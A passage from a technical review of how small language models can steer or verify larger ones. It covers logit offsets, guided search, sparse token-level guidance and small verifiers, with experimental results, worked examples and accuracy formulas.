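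| Trivia | TriviaQA | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic word problems | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| Python | CodexEval | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Python | DS-1000 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

In the best-known result, the offset closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned model, averaged over the five chat tests. That figure overstates the method's benefit. The untuned model did badly largely because it didn't respond to instructions, so almost anything that responds to them closes most of the gap. The small chat model alone closes about 76% of it by the same measure. The more useful comparison is between the third and fifth columns, which shows that the 70-billion-parameter model added 5.5 points to the small chat model's score on instructions and 9 on arithmetic.

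The method succeeds most clearly on trivia, where the combined models scored within half a point of the directly tuned large model and 7 points above the small guide alone. The guide learns from tuning to reply with a short answer in the expected form, and the extra correct answers must come from the larger model.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. With the offset, 92.3% of the 70-billion-parameter model's written answers were true, compared with 85.8% after direct tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage some of the knowledge a model gained in pretraining, while an offset leaves the parameters unchanged. But direct tuning scored 9 points higher on the multiple-choice version of the same test, which counts against this explanation. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the phrases the offset promoted most included "is a common myth"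 and "I cannot provide". Raising α made the answers steadily more truthful, but past 0.4 it also made them less informative, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often. At least part of the gain on written answers therefore seems to come from caution learned from the small model.

The offset worked much less well on arithmetic than on trivia. With the chat guide, it closed only about half of the gap, reaching 32.0% compared with 51.8% for direct tuning. A guide tuned on arithmetic problems narrowed the gap but did not close it. This guide's answer format transferred almost perfectly, with more than 99.7% of the combined model's solutions putting the final answer after four hash signs, a convention the large model itself had never been tuned on.

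For code, the guide was a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on a great deal of programming text. In three of four comparisons (two tests, each with a 13- and a 70-billion-parameter generator), the small guide did better alone than in combination with the larger model. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining does little for a model that has already specialised. The guide's further training would have taught it knowledge of programming as well as behaviour, leaving less for the larger model to add.

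### Scoring stretches of text instead of tokens

The implied reward can also be used to choose between pieces of text that the large model has written by itself. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, do this a few tokens at a time. The software keeps several unfinished answers. The large model extends each one in several ways, and the small pair scores every extended text by

log small tuned(text) − log small untuned(text)

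The software keeps the highest-scoring texts, discards the rest, and repeats until the answers are complete. In one illustration, the task is to write a film review, and the two unfinished texts are "My wife and I really" and "My wife and I indeed". The software keeps the two positive versions, which continue the first text with "like the fun story" (scoring 5.1) and the second with "liked the nice play" (4.7). It discards the versions that continue the first with "hate the boring plot" (0.8) and the second with "found it too long" (0.4).

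The score here comes from two language models, which assign probabilities to fragments as readily as to whole texts, so it can be used on fragments that a guide trained only on complete texts may misjudge. Zhou and colleagues show that the difference between the two models on a fragment predicts the final reward, though this again assumes that a small model will finish the text.

In tests of the method, a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models steered generators of up to 8 billion parameters. For positive film reviews, adding offsets to individual tokens worked best, provided that the vocabularies matched and the strength was well chosen. For summaries of Reddit posts, searching over stretches of text worked clearly better. Replacing a single word, such as "hate" with "love", can change a review's tone, whereas a summary depends on choices that span whole phrases.

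A harder test used 805 general instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo judging each answer against its own. The guide was a 7-billion-parameter chat model that won about 10% of these comparisons. With its guidance, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters improved from 34.4% to 37.9%, and GPT-3.5, which Zhou and colleagues could reach only through an API, improved from 16.0% to 20.1%. A guide that writes much worse than the generator can still improve it, because the guide's own quality cancels out of the score. The guide helps if the change that tuning made to the small model is also an improvement for the large one. These tests all measured what people or judges like, and Zhou and colleagues left open whether the search would help with questions that have a correct answer.

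*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simple search with Monte Carlo tree search. The simple search permanently drops a text once enough others score higher, whereas the tree search keeps the branches it has explored and can return to them. To choose which branch to extend next, it combines the best score found below each branch with a bonus. The bonus favours branches that the search has seldom visited, to which the large model assigns a high probability, or where the large model's next-token prediction is very uncertain. In summarisation, this raised an automatic judge's score for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters from 1.89 to 2.19.

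The tree search's gain over the older search is uneven. Ding and colleagues compared the methods on instruction following, using a 1-billion-parameter guide, eight generators and two automatic judges. The tree search came first in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The older search won the other four, all on two recent models that already followed instructions well, which are the models people would most want to improve.

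### Transferring habits of reasoning

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write long solutions in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. In 2025, two groups asked whether an offset could transfer these behaviours too. This is a more demanding test than transferring politeness or format, because behaviours such as checking must occur at the right moments over thousands of tokens.

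Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training. Averaged over six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the guide scored 33.1% alone, the large model 35.0% alone, and the combination 42.5%. Simply copying the better model can't explain the improvement, since the two scored about the same alone. On one problem, which asked for the value of a polynomial at 5, the guide answered 100 and the large model 55. The combination abandoned one method, flagged possible errors in its algebra several times, and reached the correct answer, 15.

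Longer answers alone didn't explain the gain. Inserting "Wait" to force the large model to continue, or showing it one long worked solution in the prompt, also made its answers longer, but accuracy did not improve as much and sometimes fell.

A version of the 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had fully trained to reason averaged 60.2%, so the offset recovered only about 30% of the improvement from that training. Replacing the smaller guide with a 7-billion-parameter one raised the combined score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, from 22.5% to 35.8%. But Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for the larger guide by itself, so it is unclear how much the 32-billion-parameter model contributed.

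The combined model picked up the small model's habit of checking its work, but the checks were not always reliable. In one geometry problem, it set up the equations correctly but missed the idea needed to solve them. The offset kept favouring another attempt, and the model repeated the same derivation for more than 1,000 tokens before guessing. In a problem about a game with tokens, the model correctly worked out that 21 was a winning position but then listed it among the losing ones, which hid the pattern it needed.

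*RAST*, by Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), transfers the effects of reinforcement learning in particular. Its premise is that this training adds little knowledge and mostly makes a model use reasoning habits it already has, by raising the probability of a small share of tokens. If so, the changes should look similar in models of different sizes. A 14-billion-parameter guide raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 68.6% to 80.7%, compared with 81.3% after direct training. The guided model fell much further short of direct training on the 2024 AIME, scoring 18.3% compared with 27.6%.

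### Do behaviour and knowledge simply add up?

The formula assumes that tuning would shift the large model's logits in the same way as it shifted the small model's. This means the right change in behaviour must not depend on the model's knowledge or abilities.

Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. They steered the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 using a pair of 1-billion-parameter models from a different family, OLMo 2.

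| Test | Untuned Llama 3.1 | Small tuned guide | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

On the knowledge questions, the untuned model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the guide scored only slightly higher. Together they reached 59.5%. Presumably the larger model already had much of the knowledge but rarely turned it into a usable answer. On open-ended instructions, where judges reward style heavily, the combination only matched the guide. Both results fit the division of labour that Mitchell and colleagues found.

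Ouyang and colleagues provide the most direct test of the assumption, because they applied the same offset from a 7-billion-parameter model to two larger generators. Over six mathematics tests, the offset recovered 83.9% of the gain from direct training for a 14-billion-parameter model and 63.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. It added about the same number of points to each, roughly 8.5 on average. The recovered share was lower for the 32-billion-parameter model because direct training would have added about 13.5 points to it, compared with about 10 for the other.

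They also measured how closely the offsets from models of different sizes pointed in the same direction at each token of 50 solutions. The more similar the offsets, the more of the gain the transfer recovered. The comparison covered only a handful of size pairs, but the result is what one would expect if larger models' own training teaches them things increasingly different from what a small model learns. For instance, a larger model might learn to use a harder method that a small model gets wrong.

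A model should decline to answer when it doesn't know the answer, but the offset reflects what the small model doesn't know. Suppose tuning teaches the small model to say "I don't know" when asked for Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, raising the probability of "I" from 0.02 to 0.70 and lowering that of "Paris" from 0.15 to 0.10. The large untuned model gives "Paris" 0.60 and "I" 0.02. Multiplying each by the small model's ratio of tuned to untuned probability gives 0.40 for "Paris" and 0.70 for "I", so the combined model will probably decline a question it could have answered. The opposite error is just as possible. If the small model has learned to answer confidently, the offset will make the large model answer confidently even when it is unsure. An offset can therefore help a large model express what it knows, but it doesn't show when the large model is wrong.

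New facts transfer poorly from the small model to the large one. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter guide on news articles published after GPT-3.5's training data ended, using articles that a search had found for the test questions. The guide's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the news rose by 8.8 points, but adding its offset to GPT-3.5 raised the larger model's accuracy by only 2.3 points, from 54.2% to 56.5%.

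The formula copies whatever tuning changed, so a small model can pass on unwanted behaviour to a large one in the same way.

### Vocabularies, logits and speed

Adding logits token by token requires the models to have the same vocabulary. If one model has a single token for "Kazakhstan" and another splits the word into three, there is no matching logit to add. This used to restrict guides mostly to their own model family. Zhang and colleagues remove this restriction by pairing each token with the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. With this mapping, their Qwen guide improved generators from three other families, one of them by 25.9 points on a mathematics test.

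Hayase and colleagues' more exact solution is to make every model predict the next byte instead of the next token. Computers store text in bytes, and an English letter takes up one. For each possible next byte, their software adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that would continue the text with it. Two models with different vocabularies then have predictions over the same 256 bytes, so the offset works as before. This is slower, because an English token averages about four and a half characters and the software has to take a step for each of them. Weak-to-strong search avoids the vocabulary mismatch because the small models read the generated text with their own vocabulary.

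Limited access to logits is harder to work around, which is why the experiment with GPT-3.5 used multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only five tokens and couldn't continue a partly written answer, so Liu and colleagues could adjust the choice among A, B, C and D but not steer a sentence. Searching over stretches of text needs no logits from the generator, but it has to generate text that it then discards. With GPT-3.5, Zhou and colleagues compared continuations only every 100 tokens, because each new request had to send the whole text again.

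For someone who has the weights, the main drawback is speed, since two small models have to run alongside the large one. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, this slowed generation from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, partly because the three models ran one after another. Mitchell and colleagues recovered much of the lost time by letting the small tuned model draft several tokens at once. The large model and the small untuned one then check the whole draft together, and the software keeps the tokens before the first one that the combined models reject. This made generation about 2.5 times as fast without changing the text.

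## How many words of a text need guidance

The logit offset adjusts every token, including the many that the generator would have chosen anyway. With *sparse guidance*, the guide acts only at selected tokens and the generator writes the rest alone. This can save computation, and it may make a weak guide good enough, because it needs to be competent only at the selected tokens and can do less damage at the others.

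Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 300-token answer has 30 points where guidance would help. The guide chooses well at 90% of them but spoils 2% of the other 270 tokens if it acts on those too. Guidance at every token then leaves three mistakes at the 30 points and adds about five elsewhere. A rule that confined the guide to the 30 points would avoid those five. But a rule that found only 24 of the points would leave six without guidance, so the result also depends on how well the rule identifies where guidance would help.

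### When the generator is uncertain

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) first looked for the tokens that tuning changes. They had a tuned model write answers and checked, at each token, whether its top choice was among the untuned version's top three. Where it wasn't, the untuned model was usually uncertain. Its most likely choice had a probability below 50% at over 80% of these tokens, compared with only 11% of all tokens.

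Their method works like this:

1. The large untuned generator writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a cutoff, usually 30% or 40%.
2. A small tuned guide reads the text so far and supplies the next word.
3. The generator continues from that word until it is uncertain again.

The guide supplies whole words because the guided model can turn a single token into a different word. After the token "Sure", Llama 2 tended to add "ly", and answers that began with "Surely" were usually worse. Only text passes between the models, so their vocabularies don't have to match.

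In one example, 43 children try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters immediately answered that 21 were not called back. When a guide supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", it worked through the problem and reached 17. The table gives average accuracy over eleven tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Generator and guide | Generator alone | Guide alone | Nudging | Large model tuned directly |
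| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

In most tests, about 10% of the tokens came from the guide. On a smaller sample of questions, Nudging also beat the logit offset, which acts on every token, by 5 to 10 points on average. More than half of its largest lead, with Gemma 2, came from one task, giving the last letters of several words (86.0% for Nudging, 25.3% for the offset). The offset did slightly better with Gemma 2 on all three arithmetic tests. Nudging has a clearer advantage in speed. When it stored intermediate results for reuse, it took only about 15% longer than the generator alone.

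Nudging failed when the small guide was better at the task than the large generator. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 guide solved 73.3% of arithmetic word problems alone, but only 68.5% when it nudged the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. Meta had trained the small model heavily on mathematics and code during tuning, so letting the untuned model write most of each answer wasted that training. The guide can also be too weak. When asked to praise the user in a sentence whose words all start with Y, the OLMo generator was uncertain at every token, so the guide wrote the whole reply, "Yay! You've completed you're task with delight."

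Replacing a word is a blunt intervention. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, instead adjust the generator's probabilities at uncertain points. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens:

entropy = −Σᵢ P(i) · ln P(i)

Where the entropy exceeds a threshold, the guide scores each of the ten most likely next tokens. The software multiplies each token's probability by exp(β · score), where β sets the strength, and rescales the results. The score forecasts how good the finished answer will be, much as in FUDGE. In training, though, Hu and colleagues require only that the *average* forecast over an answer's fragments match the answer's final score, which lets the forecasts differ from token to token. To check one guide, they inserted "Banana elephant purple." halfway through good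 answers. The guide scored those tokens 4.8 standard deviations below the rest, compared with 1.3 for a guide trained to give every fragment the same score.

Guiding high-entropy tokens worked better overall than guiding random tokens, the first few tokens, or tokens picked out by the generator's attention patterns. Guiding only the first few tokens was competitive on harmful requests, where the uncertain tokens cluster near the start, but worked less well on general instructions.

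The best results came from guiding between 20% and 80% of tokens, so "sparse" guidance can still mean guiding most of them. GPT-4o scored answers to 100 general instructions on a ten-point scale, and sparse guidance beat guidance at every token by 0.1 to 0.5 points for all three generators. On harmful requests, sparse guidance did slightly worse for two of the three, so the saving in computation is better established than any improvement in the text.

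Most of these guides were as large as their generators. The exceptions were a 4-billion-parameter guide for generators of 8 and 14 billion, and a 3-billion-parameter guide for an 8-billion-parameter generator. These pairs also worked, often with an even smaller share of guided tokens. This fits the idea that a weaker guide does better by acting less often, but it is a mild test because the guides were only two to four times smaller than their generators.

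### When the small model writes the opening

Another option is to put all the guidance at the start. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the first 100 tokens of more than 700 good answers with openings that large untuned models wrote for the same prompts. The untuned models gave the good openings only moderate probability, but once given such an opening, they predicted the rest of the good answer much better.

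In Weak-to-Strong Decoding, a 3-billion-parameter guide drafts an answer for a generator of 27 or 70 billion parameters. When the generator assigns six successive tokens of the draft probabilities whose geometric mean is at least 0.8, it discards the rest of the draft and continues alone. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.7, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.85, so the generator would take over. If the 0.7 were 0.3, the mean would be 0.73 and the guide's draft would continue.

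With guidance, Llama 3 70B gave answers that were both true and informative on 87.9% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 48.7%, while its accuracy on arithmetic problems stayed at 82.2%. The guide seems to affect how a model answers more than how well it solves problems. The guide solved 77.3% of the arithmetic problems by itself, but when it wrote openings for Gemma 2 2B, that model's accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 39.1%.

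These results are weaker evidence for sparse guidance than they appear. Song and colleagues do not report what share of the text the guide wrote. On TruthfulQA, the draft and the full answer had the same 512-token limit, so the guide may have written some answers entirely. The comparison also has no TruthfulQA score for the guide alone, so it is unclear how much the larger model contributed. In 57 of 100 sampled answers to general instructions, the switch between models came only after the draft had got into a detailed answer. Stricter switching rules, which leave more of the text to the guide, improved performance on those instructions.

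A method that applied a reward model's score at every token did much worse, scoring 45.9% on TruthfulQA, and took more than twice as long per token. But it used a different kind of guide, so the gap can't be attributed to how often guidance was applied. Song and colleagues also warn against very weak guides, because a nonsensical opening would mislead the generator.

### When the guide is certain

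A rule for choosing which tokens to guide can also depend on how certain the guide is. Zhu and colleagues use a 4-million-parameter guide that votes to accept or reject each token the generator proposes, and they found that it was close to 50–50 on most tokens. If such a guide acts on every token, many of its interventions are little better than chance.

The method scores each proposed token by multiplying two factors. The first is the guide's certainty, measured as ln 2 minus the entropy of its vote, so a 50–50 vote gives 0 and a 90–10 vote gives 0.37. The second is the token's rarity in a large collection of documents, on a scale from 0 to 1, so words like "the" rarely trigger an intervention. The guide may act only if the score exceeds a multiple of the average score for the last ten tokens. If it then rejects the token, the software tries the generator's next most likely one. Because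 the threshold follows recent scores, a guide whose recent votes were close to 50–50 needs only a small rise in certainty to act.

Zhu and colleagues compared this rule with letting the same guide act on every token, using five generators. At the best settings, the guide handled between 27% and 67% of tokens. An automatic judge counted a win only when an answer was both more helpful and less harmful. On three safety tests, the rule won more often than it lost in 14 of 15 comparisons, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

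The separate scores for harmlessness and helpfulness are less reassuring, because answers from the three Mistral generators became more harmful in 8 of 9 comparisons, with losses on harmlessness exceeding wins by as much as 19.6 points. Helpfulness improved in all nine. On these models, sparse guidance seems to have worked partly by making answers more helpful but less safe, which would be a poor result if safety was the reason for using a guide.

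Certainty wasn't enough by itself either. Without the rarity factor, the rule's lead over guiding every token was at most 4.5 points, compared with up to 11 with the factor. Rarity is a crude signal because "not" is a very common word that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Zhu and colleagues argue that the guide can still steer such words if it is confident enough. The rule saved hardly any time because running the generator took about 94% of the total.

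### Is alignment mostly a matter of a few tokens?

In this research, *alignment* mainly means making a model follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Alignment may involve more than a tenth of the tokens, even if tuning changes few of a model's choices and a guide can reproduce most of the effect by acting on only that tenth.

One problem is how researchers count the words that need guidance. Fei and colleagues compared the two models along an answer that the tuned model had written, so at each token the untuned model could build on what the tuned model had already got right. High agreement therefore shows that an untuned model can usually continue a good answer, but not that its own answer would have been 90% the same. In the basketball problem, a few inserted words changed nearly everything that followed.

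For some qualities, it may not matter much which tokens receive guidance. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama by adding a fixed direction to its hidden states, with no guide model. Steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering all of them. For fear or sadness, they had to steer about 70% of tokens to keep three quarters of the effect. Tone runs through a whole text, and later tokens draw on the altered hidden states of earlier ones, so skipping a token has little effect. Hu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found random selection worse than their own rules, but their guides evaluated individual tokens instead of pushing steadily in one direction.

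How many words need guidance also depends on the kind of training. According to *Sparse but Critical* (2026), reinforcement learning for reasoning often left the next-token probabilities nearly unchanged at more than 80% of positions, and sometimes at more than 98%. Fine-tuning on examples changed the probabilities at far more positions. Even where there were few changes, one of the less constrained training methods reversed some choices that the original model had been certain about. A guide used only when the generator is uncertain would miss those changes.

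### Facts and long reasoning

The number of tokens a guide must change is a poor measure of how much knowledge it needs. In the Kazakhstan example, only one token is wrong. The generator gives "Almaty" a probability of 59%, well above Nudging's cutoff, so the guide does not intervene. The entropy is about 0.83, and the threshold that worked best for Hu and colleagues was around 1, so their guide would not intervene either. Both would miss this error even though the generator is far from certain of its answer, and many errors are harder to catch because the model is more certain. In *HACK* (2025), when models gave a false answer despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, they did so with high certainty between 9% and 43% of the time.

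The guide could act under the other two rules, since one would let it draft the opening and "Almaty" is rare enough to pass the other's rarity filter. It would still need to have learned which city is the capital.

Uncertainty about a fact creates the opposite problem. If a generator splits its probability among three founding years for a museum, Nudging uses the small model's answer, although the small model is probably less accurate about museums. The rule can't distinguish this case from uncertainty about whether to begin with "Sure". This might be one reason Nudging trailed direct tuning by more than 8 points on exam-style knowledge questions with Gemma 2 and OLMo, though it matched direct tuning with Llama 2.

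The experiments don't settle how serious this is. Hu and colleagues used TruthfulQA's questions, but a reward model graded the answers for general quality rather than truth. Fei and colleagues say they have not thoroughly tested whether Nudging reduces false statements. Song and colleagues did measure truthfulness, but on questions about popular misconceptions, where a cautious style helps.

Long reasoning is even less well tested. Hu and colleagues stopped answers at 256 tokens, and Fei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues stopped them at 512. Nudging does help with short arithmetic problems, mostly by getting the generator to work in steps, but that may not prevent a wrong number in the middle of a long solution. In the game problem that Zhang and colleagues' combined model got wrong, the misplaced 21 looked like any other number, and only a reader who remembered the earlier steps could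 have spotted it.

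## Small verifiers that choose among finished answers

A *verifier* reads a finished answer and scores how likely it is to be correct. *Best-of-N* keeps the highest-scoring of N answers from the generator. Because the verifier sees the whole answer, it can compare a number in the last line with one in the first, while a guide that acts during generation has to judge from the text written so far.

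Best-of-N can succeed only if at least one of the N answers is right, and the probability of this is called *coverage*. If each answer is independently right with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In practice it grows more slowly, because a model that misses a question once will probably miss it again. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solves problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, 27% of the time on average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates that ten tries would give 96% coverage if the problems were all equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With thousands of tries, coverage did reach 98%, but the most common answer was right on only about 43% of the problems, so the hard part was picking out the right answers.

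### When checking is easier than solving

The case for small verifiers is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is clearly true of some puzzles, such as Sudoku. Filling in a grid can take a long search, but checking a full one only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and box.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured *verifier gain*, the share of answers accepted by the verifier that are right minus the generator's accuracy. Two sets of mathematics problems, a logic puzzle and Sudoku gave larger gains than questions about common sense, science or social science. Checking an answer to one of those questions takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it, as with the capital of Kazakhstan.

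Even for facts, checking an answer can be somewhat easier than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it. When training moved on to other facts, they kept the ability to check answers longer than the ability to produce them. A small model that has only weakly learned Kazakhstan's capital might therefore reject "Almaty" even if it can't produce "Astana".

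This is of limited help to a small verifier, because the experiment compared each model with itself. A large generator's factual errors mostly involve rare facts, which a small verifier may not have learned at all. Outdated facts are another problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Almaty is a former capital, so a verifier could easily accept both cities.

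### Does the verifier need to be large?

The best-known early experiment is from OpenAI. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Current models find these easy, but the largest models of the time often failed. The researchers trained a verifier in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a generator briefly on 7,500 of the problems.
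2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of those problems, and software labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone.
3. They trained a second copy of the model to predict that label after every token of a solution.

The labels were imperfect because bad reasoning sometimes produces the right number. Even so, a 6-billion-parameter generator whose verifier chose among 100 solutions did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter generator, so adding the verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

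In one test problem, the task is to find how much food a kennel needs in a week for three German shepherds that eat 5 kilograms a day each and two bulldogs that eat 3 kilograms a day each. The 6-billion-parameter model answered 49 on its own and 147, the correct total, with a verifier. A crude rule could have rejected 49, because that solution used neither of the threes in the problem.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the two sizes separately and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking thoroughly, which would explain why a small one was good enough. Consistent with this, accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter verifier rose until there were about 400 solutions to choose from, then fell, because a larger set contains more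 wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Letting the top few solutions vote on the answer helped. The best number of voters was three to five when there were 100 solutions and about 30 when there were 3,200.

Two years later, a Microsoft experiment on the same problems got the opposite result about size. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained small generators on 12.3 million practice problems that GPT-3.5 had written, with solutions in Python. A verifier then chose among 48 candidate solutions.

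| Generator | No verifier | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125M | 63.1% | 68.9% | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| 350M | 65.9% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| 1.3B | 68.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 81.5% |

The smallest generator with the largest verifier scored 76.1%, while the largest generator with the smallest verifier scored 71.7%. The best generator-verifier pair beat GPT-3.5, which scored 77.4% and had generated the training data.

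The difference is most likely due to how much the generators could still gain from being larger. After training on so much practice material, the generator with 125 million parameters was only 5 points behind one ten times larger. An early version of the 1.3-billion-parameter generator produced at least one right answer in 32 tries on 94% of problems, so most of the remaining failures came from choosing a wrong answer when a right one was available. In 2021 the 6-billion-parameter generator solved only about a fifth of the problems in one try, and a larger one presumably added many right answers to the set of candidates. Running the solutions as Python code also meant that the small generators didn't have to do arithmetic, but this probably matters less, because Cobbe and colleagues had given their models a calculator.

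The range of sizes may also matter, because a verifier with 125 million parameters could be too small to learn even the coarse heuristics properly, while one with 6 billion may already have learned most of them. The Microsoft result is not a general rule either, since the large verifier's lead over the large generator was only 1.9 points on a second set of arithmetic problems, compared with 4.4 on the first.

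Larger verifiers still do better in newer results. *AgentV-RL* (2026) tested ready-made models of three sizes as verifiers, without further training. With 128 solutions per problem, accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 62.2% with a 0.6-billion-parameter verifier, 68.0% with 1.7 billion and 79.0% with 4 billion. The largest verifier also made better use of additional solutions than the smallest. Going from 32 solutions to 128 added 5.2 points with the largest and 2.4 with the smallest.

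### How accurate are the accepted answers?

Take a verifier that simply accepts or rejects each answer. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A random answer is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. So

accuracy of accepted answers = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

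Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones. Accuracy among accepted answers is therefore 36/54, or 67%, up from 40%. Now suppose a stronger generator is right 70% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the verifier accepts 60% of them. The verifier then accepts 63 of the 70 right answers and 18 of the 30 wrong ones, which raises accuracy only from 70% to 63/81, or 78%.

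The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after acceptance = odds before × t/f

The ratio of t to f therefore measures how much a verifier helps. It is 3 in the first example and 1.5 in the second. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often doesn't help, however strict it is.

More samples don't change the ratio. If the software picks at random among the accepted answers and gives no answer when the verifier rejects them all, Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a right answer is

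(pt/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

The first factor is the accuracy of accepted answers. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and it is the only part that grows with N. For the first example this gives:

| Answers drawn | Coverage | Chance of returning a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 53% |
| 5 | 92% | 65% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 67% |

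A perfect verifier would match the coverage column, but this one reaches only 67% even with a million answers to choose from. With a single answer, it makes results worse because it rejects some right answers and has no others to choose from. Iyengar found the same with a language model that checked an agent's software repairs. When the agent made one attempt per problem, filtering out attempts that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

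*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested how a verifier's errors affect accuracy by randomly flipping some of a perfect verifier's verdicts. The generator had about 1 billion parameters, wrote 32 answers per school problem and was right 20.9% of the time. Choosing among the answers with a perfect verifier raised accuracy to 77.2%, the share of problems for which at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Flipping 10% of the verdicts lowered accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. Taking the most common answer, which requires no verifier, gave 45.5%, so it was better than using the verifier with 30% of its verdicts flipped. A verifier that checked only whether the answer had the right format reached 21.3%.

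With t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and the average p of 20.9%, the formula predicts 70% instead of the measured 53.1%. This shortfall would be expected if some problems are much harder than others. On a problem that the generator solves once in 50 tries, only 16% of the answers this verifier accepts would be right. The formula therefore has to be applied to each question separately, and the verifier helps least on the hardest questions, where it is most needed.

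The ceiling does not apply if the verifier gives graded scores and the software keeps the answer with the highest score. Accuracy for large N then depends only on how often the very highest-scoring answers are right. If they are right more often than the average accepted answer, drawing more answers keeps helping. But if a few wrong solutions get the highest scores, a large enough sample will include them, and accuracy can fall below that average. This fits the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 solutions.

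### Stronger generators make more convincing mistakes

The second example above assumed that a better generator makes errors that are harder to reject. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model generated answers and verified those of all 15 models, on more than 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers compared generators on the same problems, so the stronger ones weren't simply failing on harder questions.

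Verifiers accepted most right answers from every generator, but they rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers from strong generators than from weak ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Even if the verifier accepted every right answer, a value of 0.83 for f would make the ratio of t to f only 1.2, which would raise a generator's accuracy from 80% to 83%.

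Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other errors that show on the surface. A strong generator may omit a case at the start and then reason consistently to the end, so its solution looks sound unless the verifier detects the omission. When Zhou and colleagues used another model to search the solutions for surface errors, it found fewer the stronger the generator was.

In the same study, many verifiers checked an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results, so checking was not much easier for them than solving. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

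A 7-billion-parameter verifier was nearly as useful as GPT-4o only where GPT-4o itself helped little, namely on the easiest problems, on the hardest problems, and with strong generators. In these cases, verification added about 10 points at most.

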